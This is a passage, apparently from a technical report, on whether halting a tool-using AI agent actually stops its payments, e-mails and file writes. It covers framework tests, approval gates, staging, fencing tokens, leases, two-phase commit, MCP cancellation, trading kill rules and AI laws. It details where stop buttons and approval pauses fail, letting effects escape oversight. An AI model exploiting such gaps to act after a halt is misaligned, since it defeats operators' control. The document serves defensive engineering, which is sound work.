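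Two of the other errors come from acting too early. An employer may send a job offer before the approval process ends, and then deny approval. Or one branch of a task may reserve a room and another may send invitations that name it, before the runtime abandons the first branch and releases the room. Another error requires two independent agents, such as coding agents that publish incompatible updates to the same file without seeing each other's work.

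In the last error, which Trofimov and Novikov call phantom compensation, someone outside the system acts on an effect, and their action stands after the effect is withdrawn. Suppose e-mail D is an order for office furniture and goes out at 10:30. The operator can cancel the order at 10:45, but the supplier may already have turned away another customer. The runtime did not produce the supplier's reaction and cannot compensate for it, so the only protection is to control who can see an effect before it is final.

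Trofimov and Novikov compared six recent agent systems, including Atomix and Cordon, by their stated coverage of the eight errors. None covers all eight, and none controls how outsiders react.

### Four limits of black-box tools

Trofimov and Novikov also state four limits on what a runtime can guarantee when its tools are black boxes. They derive the limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs to future work.

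If the tool can't establish authoritatively whether a call succeeded, no protocol can both finish the task after an ambiguous call and rule out the errors above. Retrying, proceeding and compensating can each go wrong, and abandoning the task without compensation leaves an unwanted effect behind if the call succeeded. This limit on what the runtime can safely do next is closely related to the argument against G2, which concerns what the bank may still do. Halting the agent removes the need to finish the task but doesn't stop the bank from accepting E.

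Two irreversible effects can also conflict, meaning that the result depends on their order. Once both have happened, a runtime has no general way to repair the result, although a particular service may have its own way to reconcile them. Some mediator therefore has to put the calls in order before either takes effect.

The phantom-compensation example also shows that withdrawing an effect can't undo an outsider's reaction to it. This follows almost directly from what compensation means.

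The remaining limit is that a runtime can't release irreversible effects at several tools as a single unit. Mohammadi and colleagues state the same limit for Atomix. A halt between two releases leaves the first effect in place without the second, unless the harness finishes the remaining releases and so breaks G1. Avoiding this requires the tools themselves to support a step in which each one prepares its change before any commits.

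### What tools tell an operator

Most of the remedies need the tool's cooperation, so the information a tool provides to the software calling it matters. Trofimov and Novikov examined the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. MCP lets a tool's provider attach four optional yes-or-no hints, which cover whether the tool only reads data, whether it can be destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with outside systems. The protocol doesn't enforce these hints, and none of them covers how a runtime can check an outcome or compensate for an effect.

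A November 2025 revision of MCP added experimental "tasks", which give the caller a lasting identifier for checking a request's status. This helps with unknown outcomes, but the reply carrying the identifier can also be lost, so the mechanism, as Trofimov and Novikov write, "moves an unknown outcome one request earlier rather than removing it".

To see how providers use the hints, Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026. It listed 18,688 distinct servers, of which 9,234 offered a remote connection. They requested a list of tools from each of these, and 4,838 servers returned at least one tool, for 98,291 in total. One publisher, Pipeworx, provided 44,227 of the tools (45.0%) and had set all four hints on every one.

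| Share of tools | All 98,291 tools | Without Pipeworx |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| A destructiveness hint that applies | 12.9% | 11.7% |
| Declared destructive | 3.1% | 3.2% |

Without Pipeworx, almost half of the tools have no hints. The destructiveness hint appears on 65.8% of all tools but applies to few of them, because it has no meaning for a tool that only reads data.

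Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools, so the census records what providers declare, not how the tools behave. It also leaves out servers they couldn't reach and software that runs only on a user's machine. Some tools may well recognise repeated requests or let a caller check an outcome even though their providers don't declare this in a hint. A harness that reads only the hints can't use those features, so the operator has to look for them in each tool's documentation.

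## Gates, staging and fences that reach the commit

Few tools declare the features an operator would need to rule out late commits. An operator can still put its own checkpoint between the agent and the outside service, and hold each action there until it is ready to release it. The checkpoint can enforce a halt only until the action is released, so a late commit remains possible whenever the service acts after that.

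### How six frameworks handle a stop

The expectation that nothing takes effect after a stop is the last of four clauses that Khan tested:

- While a run waits for approval, no action that needs approval takes effect.
- An action that a person rejects never takes effect.
- When a paused run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
- After the caller observes a cancellation or timeout, nothing more from the run takes effect.

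Khan tested these clauses with small programs written for six frameworks, leaving out the language model so that only the framework's behaviour could affect the result. An effect logged during a pause or after a reported stop counted as a violation. The results were the same in at least three separate environments.

Whether a cancelled tool stopped in time depended on how Python ran it. Asynchronous code pauses at certain points and can end there, but the framework can't interrupt a tool running on a worker thread.

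| Framework | Cancelled on a worker thread | Cancelled as asynchronous code | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect | No result | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect | No late effect | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect | No late effect | No late effect; rejects a timeout on a synchronous tool |
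| CrewAI | Late effect | No result | Caller waits past the deadline and the effect happens |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Does not apply | Late effect | Late effect |

A developer who moves a payment tool from asynchronous code to a worker thread can therefore change what the stop button does, even if the button's own code stays the same. In JavaScript, even the asynchronous tool finished after the stop, because the language cannot interrupt a promise, its usual way of representing work in progress. The OpenAI toolkit avoids one of these failures by rejecting timeouts it cannot enforce. These results are for releases from around July 2026, and maintainers may have changed some of this behavior since.

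LangGraph also broke the third clause in both languages. When a paused run resumes, it restarts the current step from the beginning, so an effect the step produced before the pause happens twice. The frameworks from LlamaIndex, Microsoft and OpenAI save completed work and did not repeat it.

### Effects during an approval pause

An approval pause is a halt that somebody may lift. Five of the six frameworks can pause before a tool runs, while CrewAI asks for feedback only after it has run. All five let other actions take effect during the pause. If an agent requests two actions in the same step, the framework suspends the branch waiting for approval and continues with the other. By the time a person rejects the request, the other action may already have happened.

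Khan ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph to find out which effects still run while a workflow is paused for approval. All 577 effects that could run in the same step as the approval request did so. None of the 331 effects in later steps ran, and neither did any of the 363 that depended on the approval.

Khan then connected four models to LangGraph and gave them three tasks that often lead models to request several actions at once. He placed the risky action on a branch beside the approval request.

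| Model | Runs with an effect during the pause | Same runs with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| DeepSeek | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Total | 215 of 1,200 | 0 of 1,200 |

The effect escaped every time a model requested the actions together. The earlier tests had already shown that LangGraph behaves this way, so the new finding is how often models make such requests. They probably do so less often in ordinary work. Khan examined 71 batches of calls that included a risky action, made by two models on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. None paired the risky action with a harmless lookup, though GPT-4o put several risky actions together in 9 of its 52 batches.

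### A gate outside the framework

The gate in these experiments, SoundGate, is a small program that runs separately from the framework. Before a tool takes any external action, its wrapper sends the gate the run's identifier, a key that identifies the action, and whether the action needs approval. The tool may act only if the gate replies "release".

The gate keeps lists of cancelled runs, released actions, rejected actions and actions awaiting a decision. For each submission it works through five steps and stops at the first that applies:

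1. If the operator has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If the gate has already released this action for this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, add it to the waiting list and reply "held".
5. Otherwise, add it to the released list and reply "release".

The gate checks for cancellation first so that no approval can override it. When the operator cancels a run, the gate also drops the run's waiting actions, so a late approval releases nothing. If a worker thread is still running after the ten o'clock halt and submits payment A at 10:00:00.030, the gate rejects it at this first check. The gate processes one message at a time, so each submission falls clearly before or after the cancellation.

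The fourth step holds only actions that someone has marked as needing approval. The gate has no record of whether a run is paused, so it would release an unmarked payment during a pause.

The key has to stay the same when a framework repeats an action, because the gate can't detect a duplicate if the wrapper creates a new key for each attempt. If two different payments share a key, the gate blocks the second one. Khan's wrappers use keys that describe the action, such as a refund for a particular order.

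Khan also checked the gate's logic by machine and by running millions of random operations, and found two bugs. In one, a tool could resubmit a held action as though it needed no approval. The gate released it, and a later approval released it again. Khan fixed both bugs.

The gate protects only the actions that pass through it, and a developer can forget to wrap a tool. Khan demonstrated two ways to make Linux restrict a tool's process to connecting only to the gate. An unwrapped tool then fails with a network error, which is much easier to notice than a payment that bypasses the gate. File writes and shared memory need separate restrictions.

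In twenty τ-bench episodes, the gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write and blocked none of the twenty legitimate writes. The episodes took about 37 seconds with or without the gate. If the gate saves each decision to disk before replying, so that it can recover after a crash, the median delay rises to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. The wrapper does not act if it can't reach the gate, so a gate failure stops the agent's work.

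### Why an approval pause needs a gate or a queue

Khan proves a three-way proposition about frameworks with two common features. The branches of a step can run in parallel and take effect independently, and an approval request suspends only its own branch. If an action that needs approval shares a step with another effect, at least one of the following must be true:

- The framework delays the other effect until the approval is settled, and so gives up some parallelism.
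- The other effect happens during the pause.
- Every effect waits for a verdict from a component outside the step's own schedule.

The proof has three cases, depending on what delays the other effect. If nothing delays it, the effect can happen during the pause. If the step's schedule delays it, the actions no longer run in parallel. Anything else that delays it is a component of the third kind. A framework could include such a component itself, but Khan prefers a separate gate because an operator can add it without waiting for each framework to change.

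Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a system that records each finished step of a workflow so that the workflow can resume after a crash. Temporal did not repeat an effect even when it replayed the whole history. But while one branch waited for approval, an effect in another branch went ahead. Temporal's documentation contains no promise to prevent this.

Cancellation in Temporal depends on heartbeats, the regular signals that a running activity sends to the server. A tool without heartbeats took effect after the caller had observed the cancellation, while the same tool with heartbeats stopped in time. An activity that outlived its timeout also took effect late. When added to Temporal, the gate held an effect during the approval pause, as it had in the agent frameworks.

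### A payment released five milliseconds early

Suppose the gate releases a payment at 09:59:59.995 and records the cancellation at 10:00:00.000. The payment takes 200 milliseconds to reach the bank, which accepts it 50 milliseconds later, at 10:00:00.245. The payment commits after the halt even though the gate followed all five steps correctly.

Khan concedes this case, describing an approved payment that is awaiting its reply as "beyond any admission point's reach". But Khan also claims that the gate prevents a cancelled run's effects from landing after the caller observes the stop, and judges this by when the effects commit. Both statements can be true only if release and commit happen almost simultaneously, as they do in Khan's tests, which have no network delay. When the bank is across a network, the gate guarantees only that it releases nothing after the halt.

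That is slightly weaker than even G1, the promise that no request leaves the operator's side after the halt. The gate gives the wrapper permission, and the wrapper then contacts the bank. If the operating system suspends the worker for 50 milliseconds between these two steps, the payment leaves at 10:00:00.045.

A harness has the same gap between its last check and sending the request, and here the operator can close it by having the gate send the request. If Linux allows the tool's process to connect only to the gate, something other than the tool has to send the payment request to the bank anyway. A gate that sends every request gives the operator G1 without the bank's help, but not G2, the promise that nothing commits after the halt.

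### Staging in Atomix

A runtime can also reduce the number of requests in flight by sending them later. In staging, the runtime holds the agent's outside actions while the agent works through its task, then releases them together once the task passes its checks.

In Atomix, a small adapter for each tool specifies whether the runtime holds the tool's calls, as with e-mails and transfers, or sends them at once, as with hotel reservations. When the runtime holds a call, it notifies the agent that the call is queued. It can also buffer a local file write and apply it at the end.

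A held call can't return information that only the outside service has. If the agent needs the bank's reference number to write its next message, the runtime has to send the payment early or the agent has to continue without the number.

Atomix groups calls that belong together into numbered transactions and records which resources each transaction reads or changes. When all the calls in a transaction have returned, the software that coordinates the agents seals it, and no more calls can join. Each resource *r* has a frontier, a number that advances to *e* only when every transaction numbered below *e* that touches *r* has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction numbered *e* may commit when frontier(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* it touches.

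Suppose transaction 7 changes the bank details in a supplier's record, and transaction 8 uses that record to pay the supplier. Even if transaction 8 is ready first, the frontier for that record can't pass 7 until transaction 7 has finished. If transaction 7 then changes the details that transaction 8 had read, Atomix aborts transaction 8 and retries it with the new details. Otherwise, transaction 8 can proceed to an optional final check, after which Atomix releases the payment.

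An operator could respond to a halt by aborting every unfinished transaction. Atomix would then discard the buffered writes and never send the held payments. But it would also try to reverse the calls it had sent early, starting with the latest. Cancelling a hotel room requires a new request, so this clean-up would break G1. An operator who wants G1 has to switch off automatic clean-up and retries at the halt, and deal with the reservations separately.

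Mohammadi and colleagues tested whether e-mails were still sent from transactions that should have aborted. They ran 500 trials for each method, and the reasons to abort included tool failures, timeouts and outdated information.

| Method | E-mails that escaped |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 of 500 |
| Replay from a checkpoint | 200 of 500 |
| Compensation after the event | 400 of 500 |
| No protection | 500 of 500 |
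| Atomix with the e-mail tool in the wrong class | 300 of 500 |

Atomix also delivered all 500 e-mails it should have sent. Two older designs also sent no e-mails that should have been held back, but they needed roughly 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. No trial involved an operator's halt, though a halt that triggered an abort would discard held e-mails in the same way. The result with the wrong class shows how much this protection depends on the adapter's author choosing the right one.

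Atomix also helped agents recover from faults. When Mohammadi and colleagues made 30% of tool calls fail on τ-bench, an agent using Atomix completed 57% of tasks cleanly, compared with 0 to 7% for most of the alternatives. Replay from a checkpoint did about as well, at 53%, although it had let many e-mails go out in the other test.

### Staging in Cordon

Cordon gives the agent a shadow copy of the files it works on. The agent can see its own changes, but the real files don't change until the runtime has checked the whole task. Messages and other external actions wait in an outbox.

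The check follows information from one step to the next. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a secret key, summarise the log, and draft a message from the summary. The message may look harmless and no longer contain the key, but Cordon has recorded that it derives from the log and can block it. Cordon copies the file changes into place and releases the messages if the task passes, and discards both if it fails.

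Chen and colleagues built 45 workflows that each contained a risky action. An unprotected agent carried out all 45. Simplified versions of existing defences stopped 14 before they took effect and detected 5 more only afterwards, while Cordon stopped all 45 in time. When every action was approved, the average workflow took 31 seconds instead of 26, including the wait for approval. The researchers designed the workflows around the kind of risk that Cordon addresses, so it might stop a smaller share of risky actions in other tasks.

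In tests of cleanup after a failed step, Cordon's median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds and left no unwanted changes, and all 15 trials could then resume. Restoring the files with the version-control tool Git left a median of 73 differences, and none of the 15 trials could resume.

For files, staging can provide G2. A change commits only when Cordon copies it into place, and the operator controls that step. If the operator halts a script halfway through, Cordon can discard the shadow copy, and the real files are unchanged. This requires the harness and every tool to work through the runtime, but it needs no support from outside services.

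For payments, staging provides only G1, because Cordon can't recall a payment after releasing it. But the delay still helps. If the accounts agent's payments had waited until the whole batch was ready, payment B might still have been in the outbox at ten o'clock, where the operator could have discarded it.

But sending a batch also creates a short period of higher risk. If the runtime sends forty payments at once, all forty could be in flight when a halt comes a moment later. Waiting for a reply to each payment before sending the next avoids this, but if each reply takes 550 milliseconds, as payment B's does, the batch takes 22 seconds.

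*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that rechecks an agent's authority just before each action and refuses any action whose authorisation is out of date. The safety proof assumes that withdrawing authority and committing an action happen one at a time, in a single shared order. An operator can enforce that order inside its own software with a lock. But only the bank can enforce it on the bank's ledger, so stopping payment B there requires the bank to check for the halt.

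### Fencing tokens

A fencing token is a number that a receiver uses to reject requests from a sender that has lost its permission. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) gives the example of a program that holds a lease, a permission that expires unless the holder renews it. The program receives token 33 and then freezes. Its lease expires, and a second program receives token 34 and writes to the shared storage. When the first program resumes, it sends its own write as though it still held the lease. The storage has already processed a write with token 34, so it rejects the write with token 33.

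The same check can enforce a halt. Suppose the bank stores the lowest token it will accept from the accounts agent, and every payment in the current run carries token 41. To halt the agent, the harness stops sending payments and asks the bank to raise that minimum to 42. This request uses a faster connection than payment B and takes 120 milliseconds.

| Time | Event | Lowest token accepted |
|---|---|---|
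| 09:59:59.900 | Payment B leaves with token 41 | 41 |
| 10:00:00.000 | The harness stops sending payments and asks for a limit of 42 | 41 |
| 10:00:00.120 | The bank raises the limit and sends a confirmation | 42 |
| 10:00:00.150 | Payment B reaches the bank | 42 |
| 10:00:00.200 | The bank refuses B because 41 is below 42 | 42 |
| 10:00:00.240 | The harness receives the confirmation and accepts the stop | 42 |

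A slower request could reach the bank after the bank had accepted B. As with any halt notice to the bank, the harness accepts the stop only when the confirmation arrives, so B would have committed before the halt point. G2 holds for payments at this bank in both cases. The harness can safely repeat its request if the confirmation is lost, since raising the limit to 42 twice has the same effect as raising it once. But if the network stays down, the harness can't accept the stop.

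As with an expiry time, the bank has to check the token when it commits the payment. If it checked B only on arrival, at 10:00:00.150, and raised the limit at 10:00:00.170, it would still accept B at 10:00:00.200.

A fence also helps with request E, which carries token 41. If E is still on its way, the bank will refuse it whenever it arrives. The bank could also send a list of the payments it accepted with token 41. That list can't grow after the limit rises, so if E isn't on it, the operator knows that E will never commit.

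The mail service has to check e-mail D's token again immediately before sending. It accepted the e-mail at 09:59:50, when the token was still valid, and won't send it until 10:30. A fence that applies only to new requests would let the e-mail go out.

The receiver must store the limit where a crash can't erase it, and the operator must never reuse a token for a new run after a halt. Each agent also needs its own sequence of tokens, or halting one agent could block another. An operator can add this check to its own invoice database by making every write conditional on the current limit, but banks and mail providers would have to build it into their own systems. Khan compares the gate's list of cancelled runs to a fencing token, but the gate checks its list before a request leaves, while the receiver checks a fencing token when the request arrives.

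### Leases that expire

A lease lets the operator halt the agent even when the operator can't reach the bank. Suppose the bank accepts the agent's payments only while the agent has a valid ten-second lease, and the harness renews the lease every five seconds. To halt the agent, the harness stops renewing the lease.

If the harness received the last renewal at 09:59:56, the bank must have granted it by then, so the lease ends by 10:00:06. But another renewal request may already be in transit when the operator presses stop. It could reach the bank just before the lease ends and extend it by ten seconds, to 10:00:16. No later extension is possible as long as the harness sends only one renewal at a time and the bank refuses to renew an expired lease.

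The harness can therefore accept the stop at 10:00:16, plus a small allowance for clocks that run at different speeds. The bank only has to measure ten seconds, so its clock doesn't need to show the right time. As with a fencing token, the bank must check the lease at the moment it commits a payment.

A lease gives G2 for payments at that bank, with a known maximum delay and no need for a final reply. But the bank has to support leases, and a network fault of more than ten seconds will interrupt a healthy agent. A longer lease would make such interruptions rarer but slow the halt.

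Checking the lease only on the operator's side isn't enough. A worker could find the lease valid, freeze for a minute, and then send the payment after the lease has expired. The frozen program in Kleppmann's example fails the same way, so the storage has to check the token itself.

### Two-phase commit

Two-phase commit lets several systems make a change together or not at all. One program, the coordinator, decides for all of them. Gray described it in 1978, in the same notes where he named the two generals problem.

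Suppose the coordinator belongs to the operator, and the accounts agent is about to pay a supplier and mark the invoice as paid. In the first phase, the coordinator asks the bank and the invoice database to prepare. The bank checks the balance, reserves the money and records a promise to pay if the coordinator tells it to. The database makes a similar promise. Either one can refuse to prepare.

In the second phase, the coordinator writes its decision in its own log and sends it to both systems. It can decide to commit only if both have promised. Otherwise, it must abort.

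This moves the commit to the operator's side. The bank can no longer refuse after it has promised, but the coordinator can still cancel the payment until it writes "commit" in its log. If the coordinator also records the halt in that log, every decision comes either before or after the halt. The coordinator then aborts every payment still undecided at the halt, and G2 holds.

The bank may receive a "commit" decision 250 milliseconds after the halt and update its ledger then. The promise therefore has to specify that payments commit in the coordinator's log. Otherwise, an auditor who checks only the bank's ledger will find an apparent breach. The coordinator also has to keep running after the halt to deliver its decisions, so a rule against new requests must exempt those messages.

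If the coordinator fails after the bank has promised, the bank is in doubt. It can't make the payment, because the coordinator may have aborted it, and it can't release the reserved money, because the coordinator may have decided to commit. The bank has to wait until the coordinator recovers, and so do other payments that need the same money. Killing every process on the agent's computer could cause this problem, so the coordinator should run on a separate machine.

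An action held in Khan's gate doesn't lock anything at the bank. If the gate crashes, the action remains unsent. The gate can be simpler because it doesn't make several systems change together.

Two-phase commit requires every participating system to cooperate, and Mohammadi and colleagues point out that ordinary web services and mail servers don't do this. A bank would also have reason to refuse to take part, since a customer's faulty software could leave the bank's records locked.

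A reservation that expires unless the customer confirms it, like the airline seat held until 10:20, limits how long anything can stay locked. But a confirmation the agent sends just before the halt is itself a request in flight, and the service may accept it after the halt.

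## What protocols, trading rules and AI laws say about unfinished actions

Most ways of preventing a late commit need the cooperation of the service that receives the request. An operator can't force a bank, for example, to cooperate, but a protocol, an industry regulation or an AI law might require it to. Electronic trading has the clearest rules about which actions a halt can still stop. Agent protocols leave more to the receiving service, and AI laws barely address requests the agent has already sent.

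### Cancelling an MCP request

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting agents to tools, a harness sends its calls to servers, programs that offer tools and often pass calls on to an outside service such as a bank. In the revision dated 28 July 2026, MCP's *Cancellation* lets the harness cancel a request in progress. If the harness runs the server as a local program, it sends the server a notification with the request's identifier. Over HTTP, the harness closes the stream on which it is waiting for the response, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. The draft specification on MCP's official site has the same wording.

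Under the HTTP rule, a network fault can cancel a call that nobody wanted to stop. If request E used this kind of connection, losing the connection at 09:59:57 counted as a cancellation three seconds before the halt, although a server may take a while to detect the loss. Killing the harness normally has the same effect, because the operating system closes its connections. But a killed harness can't send the notification that a local server expects.

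A server that receives a cancellation should stop processing the request and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if the request is unknown, already finished or impossible to cancel. The harness receives no acknowledgement either way, so it can't determine whether the cancellation worked.

The protocol allows for cancellations that arrive late, sometimes after the server has replied. Both sides must handle this "gracefully", which the specification doesn't define, and the harness should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled. Ignoring the response is sensible when a user no longer wants an answer, but after a halt it may be the only evidence of what happened. If the harness cancels payment B at 10:00:00.000 by closing the stream, the bank can still accept B at 10:00:00.200, and the harness can't receive the reply due at 10:00:00.450. Cancelling gives the operator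 a small chance of stopping B, but the operator then can't tell whether B went through. Cancelling is much more likely to be worthwhile for a tool that runs for ten minutes.

Even a server that accepts the cancellation may not stop the tool. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit doesn't forcibly stop a tool, so a long-running tool has to check for cancellation and stop itself. If it never checks, it runs to the end and the server then suppresses its response.

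What a halt can stop depends on who runs the MCP server. If the server runs on the operator's machine, a payment that hasn't left it isn't yet initiated, and the operator can withhold the payment by killing the server. If another firm runs the server, the payment was initiated when the harness sent the call, and the operator can only request cancellation. MCP doesn't define what counts as the commit in either case. A server may finish processing a payment before the bank commits to it, for example if the bank replies only that it has queued the payment.

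### What a cancelled task may still do

Tasks began as an experimental feature of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and are now an extension whose proposal the project lists as final. A server can answer a tool call with a task identifier, which the harness can use to check progress or request cancellation. According to MCP's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" after the acknowledgement and later become "completed". A harness that treats the acknowledgement as proof that the work has stopped could therefore report a payment as cancelled before the server makes it.

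The final status doesn't settle the question either.

| Final status | Meaning | What remains uncertain about a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The server has a result, possibly an error from the tool | Whether the bank accepted it, until someone reads the result |
| Failed | A protocol error ended the request, or the task outlived its time limit | Whether the bank accepted it first |
| Cancelled | The cancellation took effect before the request completed | Whether part of the work had already taken effect |

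If a task pays forty invoices and the server cancels it after the tenth, the status is "cancelled" and ten suppliers have their money.

The harness may delete all its records of a task as soon as it requests cancellation. A halted harness should keep the task's identifier, because it may be the only way to find out what happened. It also has to check promptly, because a server may delete a task once its time limit has passed. The limits in the specification's examples are one minute and one hour, so an operator who starts investigating the next morning may find no record.

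The "input required" status is more useful for a halt. A task with this status can't proceed until the harness answers a question, so a halted harness can hold the task there by not answering. This doesn't undo changes the server made before asking the question.

### Partial results and the GOAWAY frame

The Agent Client Protocol (2026), which connects code editors to coding agents, made its cancellation message a stable feature in June. Either side can send it, but support is optional. The receiver can reply with a partial result or a standard "Request Cancelled" error. A partial result is more useful than getting no reply, as in MCP, because it might list the files an agent changed before it stopped. The error shows only that the request ended early. As in MCP, cancelling doesn't settle whether an action commits, because the editor can't recall a request the agent has already sent elsewhere.

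HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, can provide firmer evidence. It numbers the requests on a connection, and a server that is closing the connection can send a message called a GOAWAY frame. Under the standard, RFC 9113 (2022), this frame contains the highest request number that the server might have acted on. If an agent has sent payments numbered 5, 7 and 9, and the frame contains the number 5, then payments 7 and 9 have had no effect and never will unless someone sends them again. Payment 5 may or may not have taken effect.

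An operator needs this kind of information about requests in flight, but the server controls when it is sent. A GOAWAY frame from the harness wouldn't help, because it covers only requests that the server started. The client's software can also use the server's frame to identify which requests are safe to resend on a new connection, and some libraries resend them automatically. After a halt, each resend would be a new initiation, so the harness has to block it.

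### Orders that a trading firm can still cancel

In electronic trading, an order often waits at an exchange until another trader's order matches it, and the firm that sent it can usually withdraw it before then. Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, headed *Kill functionality*, requires an investment firm to be able to withdraw some or all of its "unexecuted orders" immediately in an emergency, from any trading venue it is connected to.

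Because of the word "unexecuted", the duty ends at the commit. It covers orders that have left the firm but haven't traded, which correspond to an agent's requests in flight. It doesn't cover completion, so a trade executed before the stop still has to settle, like payment C. Article 12 also doesn't cover initiation, so the firm has to separately prevent its software from sending a new order just after the cancellation.

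The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. An operator with several agents needs a similar record to be able to ask a bank to cancel only one agent's payments.

The venues must also be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders themselves, under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584*, a companion text in the handbook of the UK regulator, the FCA. They can do so when a member asks because a technical fault prevents it from deleting its own orders, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after the venue's operator or the authorities suspend trading. For an agent, the equivalent would be a stop at the bank that works even if the agent operator's computers are down.

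The companion text also lets a venue cancel or revoke trades if its trading system or volatility controls malfunction. Execution is therefore not always the commit as defined here, since the venue can sometimes still revoke the trade by itself. But this exception covers faults at the venue, so a firm whose own software has gone wrong should treat execution as the commit.

### When a cancellation arrives too late

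A request to cancel an order can arrive too late. Many trading firms and exchanges communicate through a messaging standard called FIX. FIX Trading Community's *Order State Changes* explains that each report on an order has one field for the reason for the report and another for the order's current status. The status "pending cancel" means that the receiver has the cancellation request but hasn't yet decided on it.

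OnixS's *Appendix D*, which reproduces tables from an older version of FIX, gives the example of an order for 10,000 shares that a firm asks to cancel after 2,000 have traded.

| Event | Shares traded | Shares still open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 shares trade while the cancellation request is on its way | 5,000 | 5,000 | Partially filled |
| The receiver reports that it has the request | 5,000 | 5,000 | Pending cancel |
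| The other 5,000 shares trade | 10,000 | 0 | Pending cancel |
| The receiver refuses the cancellation as too late | 10,000 | 0 | Filled |

"Pending cancel" takes precedence over "filled", so after the third event the order still appears to be awaiting cancellation even though nothing is left to cancel. The firm has to read the quantities as well as the status. MCP's tasks have no pending-cancel status, so a task with a cancellation pending can still show as "working", and the extension has no standard field for how much of the work has taken effect.

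The refusal is useful because it removes the uncertainty. *Cancel Reject Message Fields*, part of the specification from the US exchange operator Cboe, has separate codes for "too late to cancel", "unknown order" and an order that already has a cancellation or replacement pending. In the OnixS example, "too late" comes with the information that every share has traded. "Unknown order" is harder to interpret because, like a bank's reply that it has no record of request E, it rules out a later effect only if the original order can't still arrive.

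Under FIX, an order can still trade after the firm asks to cancel it. The protocol reports whether the trade or the cancellation came first, so a firm that waits for a final answer on every order before declaring a halt can truthfully promise that no order will trade afterwards. If an answer never comes, the firm has to keep waiting or drop that promise.

### The stop button in the EU AI Act

AI laws are much less specific about when an action can still be stopped. Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". As Perez explains, the provider must build it in, and people assigned by the deployer, the organisation using the system, operate it. No public authority has the power to use it. A deployer that has reason to think the system presents a risk must suspend its use and notify others, including the market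 surveillance authority. But the Act doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running.

A system that keeps sending new payments hasn't come to a halt, so the clause covers initiation. Whether it also covers actions already under way depends on what counts as a safe state. If leaving the firm uninsured between two policies is unsafe, the provider would have to make the accounts agent buy the new policy before cancelling the old one, or let the harness finish the purchase after someone presses stop. Finishing the purchase would break a promise that nothing is sent after the halt.

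The clause could therefore require an operator to finish some actions and prevent others, but it doesn't specify which, and it leaves commit and completion open. An agent that only pays invoices would probably not count as high-risk, in which case the clause wouldn't apply to it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require large AI companies to be able to do four things:

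- stop inference, meaning the running of a model to produce output
- terminate users' access
- suspend access for a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the technology down

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends.

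The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned them at least $500 million in the previous year. For the accounts agent, it would cover the model's developer, not the firm that runs the harness. The first three measures would cut the agent off from its model, so it couldn't compose new payments. But payment A is already in the harness's queue, and the harness could still send it. These measures therefore act too early in the process to guarantee even that nothing is initiated after the halt.

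The fourth measure might do more, because the bill defines an AI system to include software and tools that use AI to operate autonomously. If the developer ran both the harness and the model, shutting down the technology could include emptying the queue, though the bill doesn't define "shut down".

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these measures after a serious incident. Such incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown order, and unintended conduct by an AI system that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of its operation), notify operators and users where practical, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then verify compliance.

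At ten o'clock, a company could truthfully confirm that it had stopped inference even though payment B was still on its way to the bank. The preserved telemetry might help investigators find such payments if it included the calls the model had written. Investigators would still need the harness's records to learn which calls it had sent, and the bank's records to learn which payments had committed.

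The bill would also have the department consider measures such as moving an operation that depends on the AI to a backup system. These measures address harm that a shutdown might cause, not the consequences of actions the agent has already taken, so the bill doesn't specify whether unfinished actions must be completed either.

### Cutting the network connection

Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reported that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents on 20 August 2026, which formal guidance will later replace. The NCSC advises organisations to make sure they can always "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. According to Turner in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, ending the AI process may not be enough, and organisations may also need to restrict the agent's network access and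 cut its connection to the model.

This advice covers initiation better than the bill does. If the operator blocks the network, payment A can't go out, the harness can't resend request E, and a forgotten shell script can't upload a payment order. The block works even if the harness's own stop check is faulty.

A block doesn't stop payment B, which has already been sent, and a complete block can make the payment's result harder to establish because the bank's reply can't reach the harness. The harness also can't ask the mail service to drop e-mail D before 10:30, so the operator needs another way to contact the service. If the agent uses MCP over HTTP, the block may also break open connections, which the servers must treat as cancellations.

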